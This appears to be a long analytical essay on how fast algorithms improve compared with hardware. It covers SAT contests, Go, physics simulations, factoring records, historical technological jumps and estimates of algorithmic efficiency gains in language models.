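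In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace collected such results for SAT solving, game playing, factoring, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. She wanted to know how fast an AI might advance once its intelligence depended on improving algorithms. If algorithms reliably became twice as good every six months to five years, an intelligence explosion might take about that long. If most gains came from a few large insights, a small group that found one might get far ahead of everyone else.

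Grace concluded that algorithms had contributed 50–100% as much as hardware, measured in orders of magnitude. If computers became 1,000 times as fast, algorithms would have improved by a factor of about 30 to 1,000 over the same period. Most improvements were small, "forming a relatively smooth curve on the scale of years". Grace called the report a collection of first glances. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats her estimate "with low confidence".

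### SAT contests

The organisers of the SAT competition run all the solvers on the same machines. Grace compared the contests of 2007, 2009 and 2011, which used similar processors, so most of the change came from software. For 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in two successive contests, she divided the best time in the later contest by the best time in the earlier one. The ratio averaged 0.65, so solving times fell by 19% a year. For randomly generated problems, solving times fell by 12% a year on the quicker ones and 29% on the slower ones. The summary of her report gives a lower range, 5–15%.

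Progress varied widely between individual problems. The ratios of new to old solving times were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, though a few problems took two to ten times as long as before. If the spread were exactly even, one problem in ten would be solved at least ten times as fast within two years, and one in a hundred at least a hundred times as fast. Problems that had first taken more than 100 seconds improved by 24% a year, compared with 9% for those that had taken less than a second.

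Grace's way of averaging also limits how much a jump can affect the average. In the sum of the ratios of new time to old, a problem that now takes a tenth of its former time adds 0.1, and one that takes a millionth adds almost nothing. The second speedup is 100,000 times larger but lowers the average only slightly more.

Older timings collected by the SAT researcher João Marques-Silva include much larger jumps. One circuit-testing problem took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, a speedup of about 16,000 times. By 2001, solvers were only another 11 times faster on it. On a similar problem, they became 34 times faster between 1994 and 1996, and no solver could solve a third, based on a circuit that multiplies numbers, even in 2008. Grace could not establish which hardware he used, but no computer became thousands of times faster in two years. The largest jump coincides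 with the introduction of clause learning in the solver Grasp.

The 16,000-fold speedup is as large as the low-compute view requires, and it came within two years on a practical kind of problem. But Marques-Silva chose his examples to show how fast solvers had improved. The new solvers also saved only half an hour of one computer's time on this problem, and engineers could use them to check larger circuits.

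### Go

Go players rank themselves in steps that correspond to handicap stones, the extra stones a weaker player places on the board before the game starts. Grace found that Go programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades, and that faster hardware could account for around half of this. Progress was less even over short periods. In the Ing Challenge, an annual match against strong young players, the handicap at which programs could win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and did not change in another three.

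The main change of method in this period was Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006. Chess-style search works poorly in Go because a typical position has about 250 legal moves and nobody had found good rules for judging who is ahead. Coulom's program instead played many quick, partly random games, called playouts, from the current position to the end, counted the wins, and used the results to decide which moves to examine further. A common version of the method next tries the move with the highest value of w/n + c√(ln N / n), where w is the number of wins in n playouts of that move, N is the total number of playouts so far, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves rarely tried.

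Grace did not isolate the effect of this method. She found that each doubling of playouts added around 100 Elo points, with diminishing returns, whereas the older programs, which relied on hand-written knowledge, gained little from faster machines. Later refinements also greatly reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of play. MoGo, a leading program of 2008, played about as well with 64 playouts per move as the weaker program FatMan did with 1,024.

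Zen, another leading program, improved by about one rank a year from 2009 to 2013, so the new method did not push progress far above the old trend in those years. Programs may still have jumped by a few stones around 2006. David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go, warned Grace that estimates from before programs played regularly on public servers were poor.

The steady trend did not last. In tests that Google DeepMind published in 2016, its neural-network program AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other leading Go programs. AlphaGo used more hardware during play than its opponents and had taken weeks to train, so the result does not measure an algorithmic gain. But someone extrapolating from Grace's ratings in 2013 would not have expected it.

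### Simulations

For physics, Grace relied on a 2004 report by David Keyes and colleagues. In simulations of the hot gas in fusion reactors, better methods had contributed about as much to progress as better hardware. The report argued for more spending on such simulations, so its authors probably chose examples that had improved a lot.

Its most extreme example is the simulation of spin systems, which are grids of tiny magnets that each point up or down. Physicists use them to study how a material loses its magnetism when heated. Between 1970 and 1995, faster computers sped up these simulations by three orders of magnitude, and better algorithms sped them up by another seven.

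Some of this gain came in a large step. The standard method considers one magnet at a time and flips it with a probability that depends on its neighbours. Near the temperature at which magnetism disappears, the magnets form large groups that point the same way, and single flips take a long time to turn a group around. On a grid L magnets wide, the number of passes needed to reach a fresh arrangement grows roughly as L². In 1987 Robert Swendsen and Jian-Sheng Wang found a way to flip whole groups at once, which makes the number of passes grow much more slowly with L. On a grid 100 magnets wide, this can reduce the number of passes by a factor of a thousand or more.

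This is close to the kind of precedent that would support the low-compute view. Physicists had been running these simulations for decades and wanted the results, and one new algorithm cut the computation required about a thousandfold. But the reduction is this large only near the critical temperature, and the method works poorly for many other materials, such as those whose magnets pull in conflicting directions.

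### Factoring

Factoring a number means finding the primes that multiply to give it. RSA encryption relies on this being hard when the number is the product of two large primes. In 1991 the company RSA published a list of such numbers as a challenge. The record grew from about 20 digits around 1970 to 232 digits in 2009, or roughly 5.5 digits a year. Grace could not say how much of this growth came from hardware. The computation used to set a record had grown about ten-thousand-fold since 1990, partly because people were willing to use more machines for longer.

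Two algorithms, the quadratic sieve and the number field sieve, account for the main steps since 1980. Both look for two squares whose difference is a multiple of the number to be factored. For example, subtracting 1,357 from 37² leaves 12, and subtracting it from 40² leaves 243. Neither remainder is a square, but their product, 2,916, is 54². Multiplying 37 by 40 and subtracting 1,357 gives 123, and 123² − 54² = 69 × 177, which is a multiple of 1,357. The largest number that divides both 69 and 1,357 is 23, which gives the factorization 1,357 = 23 × 59.

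For large numbers, the hard part is finding remainders made up only of small primes, as 12 and 243 are, so that some of them multiply to a square. Carl Pomerance's quadratic sieve of 1981 avoids testing the remainders one by one, because each small prime divides them at regular intervals. The number field sieve, which grew out of a 1988 idea by John Pollard, works with much smaller numbers, which are more likely to consist of small primes. Both methods end with a matrix step that determines which remainders to multiply together.

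For a number N, the quadratic sieve takes roughly e^√(ln N · ln ln N) operations. The number field sieve takes roughly e^(1.923 (ln N)^(1/3) (ln ln N)^(2/3)), which grows more slowly. Its advantage therefore grows with the size of the number, and was small at first. The programmer Hermann Stamm-Wilbrandt factored the 100-digit RSA-100 with both methods on one desktop processor. The number field sieve took under eight minutes on six cores, and the quadratic sieve took an hour and a half on one core, or about twice the processor time. The quadratic sieve is still useful for numbers of this size. Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs* (2026) uses it to factor RSA-100 in less than a minute on a single H100.

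In 1996, a team factored the 130-digit number RSA-130 with the number field sieve in about a seventh of the time that the quadratic sieve would have taken. Starting from that ratio, the running-time formulas for the two algorithms imply that the number field sieve is about 600 times faster at 232 digits and 1,500 times faster at 250. The gain from this one discovery has therefore grown as records have moved to larger numbers.

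The formulas also give a rough answer to the question Grace left open. The record in 1990 was 116 digits. With the quadratic sieve, factoring 232 digits would take about 200 million times as much computation as factoring 116, but the computation actually used grew only about ten-thousand-fold. Better algorithms and programs therefore cut the computation needed by a factor of around 20,000 over 19 years, about as much as the growth in compute contributed. The formulas leave out smaller terms, so this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

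The next table brings the records up to date. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks them, lists all but the first.

| Number | Digits | Date | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-768 | 232 | December 2009 | about 2,000 core-years |
| RSA-240 | 240 | December 2019 | 900 core-years |
| RSA-250 | 250 | February 2020 | 2,700 core-years |
| RSA-260 | 260 | September 2026 | 13.5 GPU-years |
| RSA-896 | 270 | September 2026 | about 30 GPU-years |
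| RSA-270 | 270 | November 2026 | none given |

All six records used the number field sieve. After 2009 the records grew by little more than two digits a year, less than half the earlier rate. RSA-240 should have been a little over twice as hard as RSA-768, but it took less than half as many core-years. That is a saving of about a factor of five in ten years, some of it from faster processor cores. *795-bit factoring and discrete logarithms*, the team's announcement, attributes 800 of the 900 core-years to sieving and 100 to the matrix step. Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020) credit variants of the algorithm and a good choice of parameters for making the work take much less computation than earlier records implied. On the same machines they also computed a discrete logarithm, a related problem in cryptography. After allowing for hardware, they estimated that algorithms and software had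 cut the computation for that problem to about a third of what the 2016 record implied.

The factoring records of 2026 came from moving the calculation to GPUs. *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* (Hall, 2026) quotes Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the RSA-250 team, who expected RSA-260 to take about three times as much computation as RSA-250. That would have been some 8,000 core-years with the software of 2020. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260 with about $414,000 worth of GPU time (kjfriedo, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*). AI coding agents helped him adapt an existing program, which made sieving about ten times cheaper than the best previous public method. Sixteen days later, an Anthropic researcher factored RSA-896 with the help of Claude and idle GPUs (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days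 After RSA-260*).

This was a small compute overhang. Suitable GPUs had been plentiful for years, and once someone wrote good software for them, two records fell within weeks. But the saving was only about tenfold. If ten more digits triple the work, a tenfold saving adds about 21 digits, or four years of progress at the rate Grace measured.

### Smooth averages and rare steps

The survey of 113 algorithm families found rare, large steps, while Grace found smooth curves. Both findings can be true of the same history. Suppose a contest has 100 problems, and each year three of them become 1,000 times faster to solve while the other 97 stay the same. The average gain is 0.09 orders of magnitude, or 23%, every year, even though no problem improves gradually.

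Digits and ratings also rise roughly with the logarithm of compute, so a large reduction in the work needed looks like a modest rise. If every ten extra digits takes three times the work, a thousandfold reduction in the work of factoring would add 63 digits, or 11 years of progress at the old trend. Gains that grow with scale, such as those from the number field sieve, also arrive gradually.

Contests and records also include gains from faster code and better settings, which the survey leaves out. The survey goes back to the first algorithm for each problem, when large improvements were easiest, whereas Grace's contest data begin decades after researchers started working on SAT.

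Which pattern is the better guide to AI depends on how many separate methods general AI needs. If it requires many skills, each with its own methods, jumps in single skills should average out, as they do across SAT problems. If one learning algorithm supplies most of the skills, as Byrnes expects, general AI is more like a single problem, and single problems have sometimes improved in jumps of a thousandfold or more.

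### Jumps in the history of technology

The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden progress across technology more widely, hoping to learn how likely it is in AI. It measured each jump by how many years the previous trend would have taken to produce the same advance. The bomber that made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919 averaged 106 knots, roughly four times the speed of the fastest ocean liners. AI Impacts (2015) counts this as 351 years of progress.

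*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarises results for 37 trends. Ten events clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, and five more brought between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 departed from the best-guess trend by at least ten years, but the earlier data were too irregular for this to be remarkable.

The ten largest jumps include those made by a pyramid, a ship, a bridge, a long-range gun, two telegraph cables, nuclear weapons and a superconductor. None came from an algorithm. Some seem to have happened because somebody was willing to pay for something unusually big. Nuclear weapons drew on a newly discovered source of energy. Explosives had become roughly four times as powerful for their weight over about a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons were over 2,000 times as powerful for their weight as the best of those explosives.

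The Atlantic flight produced a jump for a different reason. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903 but could not fly far enough to cross the ocean. When their range reached about 1,600 miles, 16 years of gains in speed appeared in the record at once. The first intercontinental missile caused a similar jump in 1957, and Grace thinks that people watching the speed of rockets could have predicted it. A new approach to AI could also cause a jump if it improved for years on small tasks before it could compete with the leading systems.

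The size of a jump, measured in years of progress, depends heavily on the assumed trend. The steamship Great Eastern, launched in 1858, was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. That jump equals roughly 400 years of progress if ships had been growing linearly or exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years if their growth was accelerating, as the naval data suggest.

Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes them harder to find in fast-moving fields. If the compute needed for a given language-model result falls threefold a year, a sudden thousandfold saving equals only 6.3 years of progress. That is below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, although the saving could be large enough to create an overhang. AI Impacts' failure to find a ten-year jump in chess is therefore weak evidence about whether a thousandfold saving is possible in AI.

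### Selection

The frequency of these jumps is hard to interpret because of how researchers found them. AI Impacts (2019) gathered about ninety suggestions of changes that might have been discontinuous, many from questions posted on Facebook and Quora, and then looked for data. It found at least one large, clear jump in 32% of the trends it studied. Separately, *A prior for technological discontinuities* found a big jump in 12 of 50 technologies. The 32% figure probably overstates how common jumps are in technology generally, because people suggested those cases as possible discontinuities.

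Selection affects the record of algorithms too. Grace warns that people report on the problems where progress was fastest, and she trusts contests planned in advance more than examples chosen afterwards. The SAT data support her. The contests show gains of tens of percent a year, while the retrospective examples include an improvement by a factor of thousands in two years. She also points out that qualities that are easy to measure tend to improve faster than others. If she is right, the record overstates how fast algorithms usually improve.

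Long-run records may also understate how lumpy progress is. When Paul Christiano asked for evidence from old chess programs, a critic objected that he had chosen a field with slow, consistent progress. If a single discovery solves a problem completely, people stop holding contests for it, so there is no long record to study. Christiano answered that he knew of very few cases in which one paper had saved many orders of magnitude on a problem that anyone already cared about. He thought people had usually found such breakthroughs before the problem mattered.

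Around 2012, researchers in verifiable computation, which lets a weak computer check the work of a powerful one, reported cutting the computation required by 20 orders of magnitude in about three years. This fits his answer, because the original methods had been so slow that nobody used them. The cluster method for spin systems is a better example for the critic, because physicists had been running the older simulations for decades.

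### Why algorithms and hardware improve at similar rates

After seeing a draft of Grace's report, the economist Robin Hanson asked why algorithms and hardware should improve at such similar rates, seemingly within a factor of two of each other. Huge companies develop hardware through large, closely coordinated research programmes, while many small groups develop algorithms, mostly by working on their own problems and copying each other.

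Hanson considered several possible common causes. Digital technologies may improve quickly because people can reason about them formally, but he doubted that all of them improve quickly. Better programming tools may help both chip designers and algorithm researchers, although neither group seems to give them much credit. Better algorithms could also make each new generation of chips possible, but that did not match the accounts he had heard.

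Hanson preferred the idea that better hardware leads to better algorithms. Researchers may always have more promising ideas than they have the computing power to try, so each new generation of machines lets them test more. He later added another version, in which people already know better algorithms but can't use them until machines are large enough to make the overhead worthwhile. The number field sieve fits this version, since it hardly helps with factoring numbers below about 100 digits.

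A scale-dependent gain can produce the coincidence by itself. Suppose an old algorithm takes n² steps and a new one takes n. If compute grows by a factor of C, users of the new algorithm can handle problems C times as large. The new algorithm is n times as fast as the old one on a problem of size n, so its advantage also grows by a factor of C. If progress is measured on the largest problems of the day, algorithms will seem to improve exactly as fast as hardware, even though nobody has discovered anything since the new algorithm. With other exponents the two rates can differ, but the algorithmic gain still grows with compute.

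Algorithms and hardware may also seem to have improved at similar rates partly because the examples came from fields chosen for their progress. The rates look less alike in the survey of 113 algorithm families, which were not chosen that way. On problems of moderate size, the median family improved far more slowly than hardware, while a few improved much faster.

When Hanson wrote, processors had stopped getting much faster at sequential work but could still do more and more things at once. His preferred explanation therefore led him to expect algorithms for parallel machines to keep improving and progress on other algorithms to slow. The recent advances in factoring and linear programming on GPUs agree with this, though two cases are weak support. He also inferred that algorithms would improve more slowly once hardware did, and that an AI working on its own algorithms was less likely to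 make huge gains. If he is right that testing ideas takes ever more computing power, finding an algorithm may take a lot of compute even if running it takes very little.

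## Measurements from machine learning: does AI follow the same pattern?

Machine-learning researchers have also measured algorithmic gains in their field. Because a training run produces a model that gives better or worse answers, they have to decide how good the answers must be before they can time an old program against a new one on the same problem.

### Fixing a score and comparing the compute

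Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by choosing a score on a test, finding the least training compute that reached it in an earlier year and in a later one, and dividing the earlier figure by the later. If training a network to recognise 80% of a set of pictures took 10¹⁸ FLOP in one year and 10¹⁷ FLOP three years later, the algorithmic gain is tenfold.

OpenAI made the first well-known measurement of this kind in 2020. It found that a 2019 network could match the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that drew wide attention to deep learning, with 1/44 of the training compute, a gain of 72% a year. This is the 44-fold figure that Ngo put to Yudkowsky. In 2022 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to many image networks instead of following a single score. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved every nine months,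 a 2.5-fold gain each year.

Language models are usually scored by their loss. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word fragment, and its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the fragment that came next. A loss of 5.3 corresponds to a choice among 200 equally likely fragments, and a loss of 4.4 to a choice among 81. Researchers call this number of choices the perplexity. The loss never reaches zero, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next.

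Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* compares 231 models by loss, date and training compute. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. That is a 2.8-fold gain each year, which compounds to roughly 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Physical compute grew about 10-million-fold over the same period, so it contributed more than algorithms did. MIT CSAIL's *From recurrent networks to GPT-4* reports that the same research team found no sign of algorithmic progress speeding up or slowing down.

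A 22,000-fold gain in eleven years is as large as the low-compute view requires. But the estimate comes from comparing published models, and the developers with the most compute often had the best algorithms too, so the effects of compute and algorithms are hard to separate. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could lower the total by about a factor of ten. The estimate also doesn't show which discoveries produced the gain.

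### Replacing one component at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain with ablation experiments. They trained a small modern language model with 3.6 million parameters, then replaced one component at a time with an older or simpler version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

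| Newer component | What it does | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | computes each unit's output from its input | 1.17 |
| Rotary encoding | marks the order of the word fragments | 1.44 |
| Normalisation before each layer | keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.87 |
| AdamW | works out how to adjust the parameters at each step | 1.67 |
| Cosine schedule | makes the adjustments smaller as training goes on | under 1.05 |

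These gains do not multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues replaced four of the components together, the combined gain was a factor of 1.33, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 3.55. They compare this to putting a Model T Ford's engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T. An ablation of one part can therefore exaggerate how much that part contributed.

The largest change in the period was from LSTMs to Transformers. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a text one fragment at a time and keeps information from earlier fragments in a memory of fixed size. A Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, computes each prediction directly from all the earlier fragments, with a weight for each. To reach a loss of 5.3, a modern Transformer with all the newer components needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM.

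Published estimates for three other changes raise the total gain to about 76-fold, which is still less than a hundredth of 22,000. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many sub-networks for each fragment of text, give a twofold gain. Better training text gives up to threefold, and better ways of splitting text into fragments give about 1.6-fold. For training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain may have been only about 20-fold if we leave out the uncertain estimates for training text and text splitting. Chips that doubled in performance every two years would have improved more than that in a decade.

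### Two changes that matter more at larger scale

To look for the missing factor, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and compared how their losses fell as compute rose. If C is the training compute in FLOP, the best results followed these two curves:

- Transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)
- LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The Transformer's exponent is larger, so its loss falls faster as compute increases. For the two losses to stay equal, each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute requires a 24-fold increase in the LSTM's, so the algorithmic gain grows by a factor of about 2.4. In the experiments, the gain rose from 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 to 29 at a loss of 4.4. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2017 gives a gain of about 77.

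The other scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers divided compute between model size and the amount of training text. Training a model with N parameters on D fragments of text takes about 6ND operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that developers should increase both in about equal proportion, and used this rule to train a model called Chinchilla. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the models in the earlier experiments. The table applies Gundlach and colleagues' formulas for the two rules. The gain is how much less compute a developer following the newer rule needs to reach the same loss.

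| Training compute (FLOP) | 2020 rule: parameters, fragments | Chinchilla rule: parameters, fragments | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.4 billion, 12 billion | 0.6 billion, 26 billion | 1.2 |
| 10²² | 41 billion, 40 billion | 5 billion, 320 billion | 3.4 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.2 trillion, 140 billion | 41 billion, 4 trillion | 18 |

Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gains for a large 2023 training run, which they take to be 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Replacing LSTMs with Transformers that still follow the 2020 rule gives a 352-fold gain. The Chinchilla correction multiplies that by 3.7 and everything else by another 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. The first two changes, which both depend on scale, account for 88% of the total in orders of magnitude. The 22,000-fold estimate is 6.5 times larger than this total, and the difference may come from better data, other innovations or errors in either estimate.

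The total depends on a long extrapolation, because the largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters and took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, almost five orders of magnitude less compute than the runs of 2023. If the difference between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, with the curves still passing through the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total would range from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also had much less practice tuning large LSTMs than large Transformers, and a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The total is therefore uncertain by about an order of magnitude in each direction, but the two scale-dependent changes account for most of it in all these variants.

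A commenter on Byrnes's essay about the study objected that experiments this small could miss gains that appear only at scale. The results partly address this objection for the components tested. Replacing four newer components with older ones lowered the Transformer's exponent from 0.093 to 0.089. If that small difference is real and persists, the four components' combined gain would grow by less than a factor of two between 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. The objection is stronger for methods that nobody tested, such as newer kinds of mixture-of-experts model.

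### How one old change can look like yearly progress

Suppose a laboratory switches from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018, then keeps the same algorithm but quadruples its training compute every year. In 2018 it uses 10¹⁹ FLOP. An LSTM would have needed 10²¹ FLOP for the same result, so the gain from switching is 100-fold. By 2023 the laboratory uses about 10²² FLOP. The gain grows by a factor of 2.4 for each tenfold increase in compute, so it has risen to about 1,400-fold.

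An analyst who compared each year's model with an LSTM would conclude that algorithms had improved by about 70% a year, but would find no improvement if the comparison were with the 2018 Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues get a similar result when they extrapolate their own measurements. The same series of mixture-of-experts Transformers improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs and not at all relative to ordinary Transformers.

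The same thing happened in factoring, where the number field sieve's advantage grew for decades because people used it on larger numbers. Christiano distinguishes better chess software from software better adapted to bigger computers, and much of the measured progress in language models was of the second kind. So an eight-month halving time doesn't mean that someone with a fixed amount of compute could expect to need only half of it for the same work eight months later.

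The size of this distortion depends on how far back the comparison goes. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a made-up example of how companies probably measure yearly gains. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so the company reports a 3.3-fold gain. If it instead tried the 2026 algorithms at 10²⁵ FLOP, the gain might be 2.5-fold. Most of the reported gain would then be available without more compute. Davidson asks companies to publish the real numbers.

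### Better data and faster code

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes uses these experiments to argue that developers have improved the core learning algorithm surprisingly little. Apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, he estimates that the gain since 2018 is probably less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. He allows two- to threefold for mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5-fold for the smaller components in the experiments, and about twofold for methods the study left out. He attributes the rest of the improvement to better data, faster code, methods for handling longer texts, and new kinds of training that he does not count as efficiency. He says he wrote the essay quickly and has never trained a language model.

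Faster code can save a lot of compute at first. Byrnes guesses that tuning the code to the hardware could make a hasty first version 20 times faster, and that another threefold speedup might still be possible many months later. But these savings cannot continue indefinitely, because each chip has a maximum speed. According to a commenter, large training runs achieved 30% of their chips' peak speed in 2019 and between 38% and 55% in later runs. Engineers had worked hard to keep this share from falling as clusters grew.

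This work can also lead people to count the same gain twice. Byrnes imagines a company that achieves 60% of peak speed, buys more chips, drops to 40% because of delays between them, and then gets back to 60% with better code. The company might count that as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and also count all the new chips as added compute. He suspects that similar double counting inflates an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who put the gain at about fourfold a year in 2025. Byrnes thinks this rate implies a gain of at least 3,000-fold over seven years, far more than he can account for. Some readers replied that Amodei meant only the current rate. Byrnes also acknowledges that Amodei can see results that Anthropic does not publish.

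Several readers thought Byrnes's total was too low. One pointed out that Gundlach and colleagues had tested about six of more than forty innovations, and that Muon, a newer optimiser, saves about half the compute by itself. Gundlach replied that they had set out to explain Epoch AI's estimate, which ends in mid-2023, and that he considered the later methods important.

The same reader compared three families of models on a test of everyday reasoning. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched the scores of two families from 2023 with roughly a tenth of the compute, even though it followed the older rule for model size. The reader took this as evidence of a large gain from unpublished methods. Byrnes thought better data was at least as likely an explanation, because Gopher learned from about 20 times as much text from books. The comparison is consistent with both explanations. It shows that models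 of the same era can differ roughly tenfold in efficiency without anyone outside the company knowing why.

Data and algorithms are also hard to separate. Programs select much of the text that developers use, and other models write some of it. One reader argued that the self-play games from which the Go program AlphaGo Zero learned were a product of its algorithm. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and a score for the result determines how its parameters change. The same reader argued that using this method on problems with checkable answers should count as an efficiency gain, because it lets a small model match a larger one. Byrnes agrees that such methods matter, but thinks Epoch AI's and Amodei's figures do not refer to them.

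Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small language model by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher. Nanochat matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Karpathy estimates that training GPT-2 took a week on specialised chips and cost about $43,000. Training nanochat took three hours on eight H100 chips and cost $73, so the cost of reaching GPT-2's level on these tests fell about 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests one way to break down this reduction.

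| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Faster code | 2.5 |
| Better training text | 8 |

The saving is 100-fold, or 93% a year, without the cheaper hardware, and 12.5-fold, or 43% a year, without the better text as well. Byrnes chose the factors to multiply to 600, so they show that his account is possible but do not confirm it. His largest factor is for text. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, whereas nanochat learned from a carefully selected set of educational pages, which should help on tests of knowledge. If general AI learned mainly from its own experience, as Byrnes expects, this part of the saving would not apply.

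Another measure of recent progress comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Because the hardware stays the same, the competition is one of the closest equivalents in AI to running old and new solvers on one computer. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up to the ablation study, uses the speedrun's results to estimate how much more efficient developers have made training. A commenter on Byrnes's essay found that the early records had brought larger improvements than the later ones. But the competition rewards faster code as well as fewer operations, and its models are far too small to show how much a change would help at 10²⁵ FLOP.

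### Faster estimates for recent years

Estimates that use test scores instead of loss are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests. Most tests are useful for only a few years, because early models fail nearly every question and later ones get nearly all of them right. But many models have scores on several tests, so a statistical model can place all the models and tests on one scale of ability and difficulty.

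To get an algorithmic gain from this scale, they needed to know how much ability rises with compute when the algorithm stays the same. They measured this with three generations of Meta's Llama models, each of which includes several sizes trained in the same way. On average, ability rose by 0.168 units when compute grew by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Among the leading models, ability rose by 0.297 units a year beyond what their extra compute would explain. A year of algorithmic progress therefore raised ability as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

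This estimate is very uncertain because it depends heavily on the Llama models. The first two generations give gains of five- and fourfold a year, while the third gives twentyfold. The full range is from no gain to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test whether the gain depends on scale, so they assumed it does not. Their method also counts everything that raises test scores, including better data and the training of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Even if the overall gain is sixfold, the gain from the core learning algorithm could be much smaller.

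*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates the rate at 16- to 60-fold a year. It takes a level of ability, such as a leading model's score, and tracks the least training compute anyone has since used to reach it. The average trend across many levels is a fall of 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or about 60-fold.

A commenter on that post argued that the result comes mainly from two models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. If a developer reaches a new level of ability with ten times the compute that the best available methods would need, and those methods become six times as efficient within a year, the next developer needs only a sixtieth of the original compute, even though the methods have improved only sixfold. The higher figure therefore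 overstates how fast algorithms improve, though it is useful for predicting how soon others can match a leading model.

In December 2026, Anthropic's Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, although he still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Consistent with this, most Claude models of 2026 can do far more than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, but took less than five times its training compute. According to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), Kaplan gave large-scale reinforcement learning as an example of algorithmic progress, but Anthropic did not say how much each method had contributed. His statement therefore supports a large total gain but does not show whether it came in many small steps or a few large ones.

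Loss has recently begun to fall faster. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss on text from OpenAI's own code for the models OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to these measurements and finds that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. These losses reflect compute, data and algorithms together, so they do not show how much of the fall came from algorithms alone. They also leave out reinforcement learning, which takes place after the model has learned from text. But they suggest that the steady progress Epoch AI found up to 2023 may not have continued.

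### Training efficiency and the price of use

The falling price of using AI, which people often cite as evidence of algorithmic progress, does not by itself show that models have become cheaper to create. *The Price of Progress*, a separate study by Gundlach that Byrnes quotes, found that the cost of running a model of fixed quality fell about threefold a year among openly available models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Byrnes thinks most of this fall came from distillation.

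In distillation, developers train a small model (the student) on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). The student can learn from the teacher's worked solutions or from the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next token, which contain more information than the single token in ordinary text. The student usually does better than a model of the same size trained only on ordinary text.

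Byrnes gives an example with invented numbers. One developer distils Claude Opus 3.5 into a model with 100 billion parameters, and another distils the stronger Opus 4.5 into one with 40 billion. Distilling from a stronger model makes up for the smaller size, so both get the same test scores. At two operations per parameter, the compute needed to run a model with these scores has fallen from 2 × 10¹¹ to 8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per fragment. But the second developer could not have made the smaller model without Opus 4.5, which may have taken more compute to train than Opus 3.5.

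As one reader pointed out, distillation probably narrows the gap between a small student model and its larger teacher only once, when developers first adopt it, and afterwards small models improve only as fast as large ones. But if the teachers keep improving, ever smaller students can reach any given score, and the price of reaching it keeps falling.

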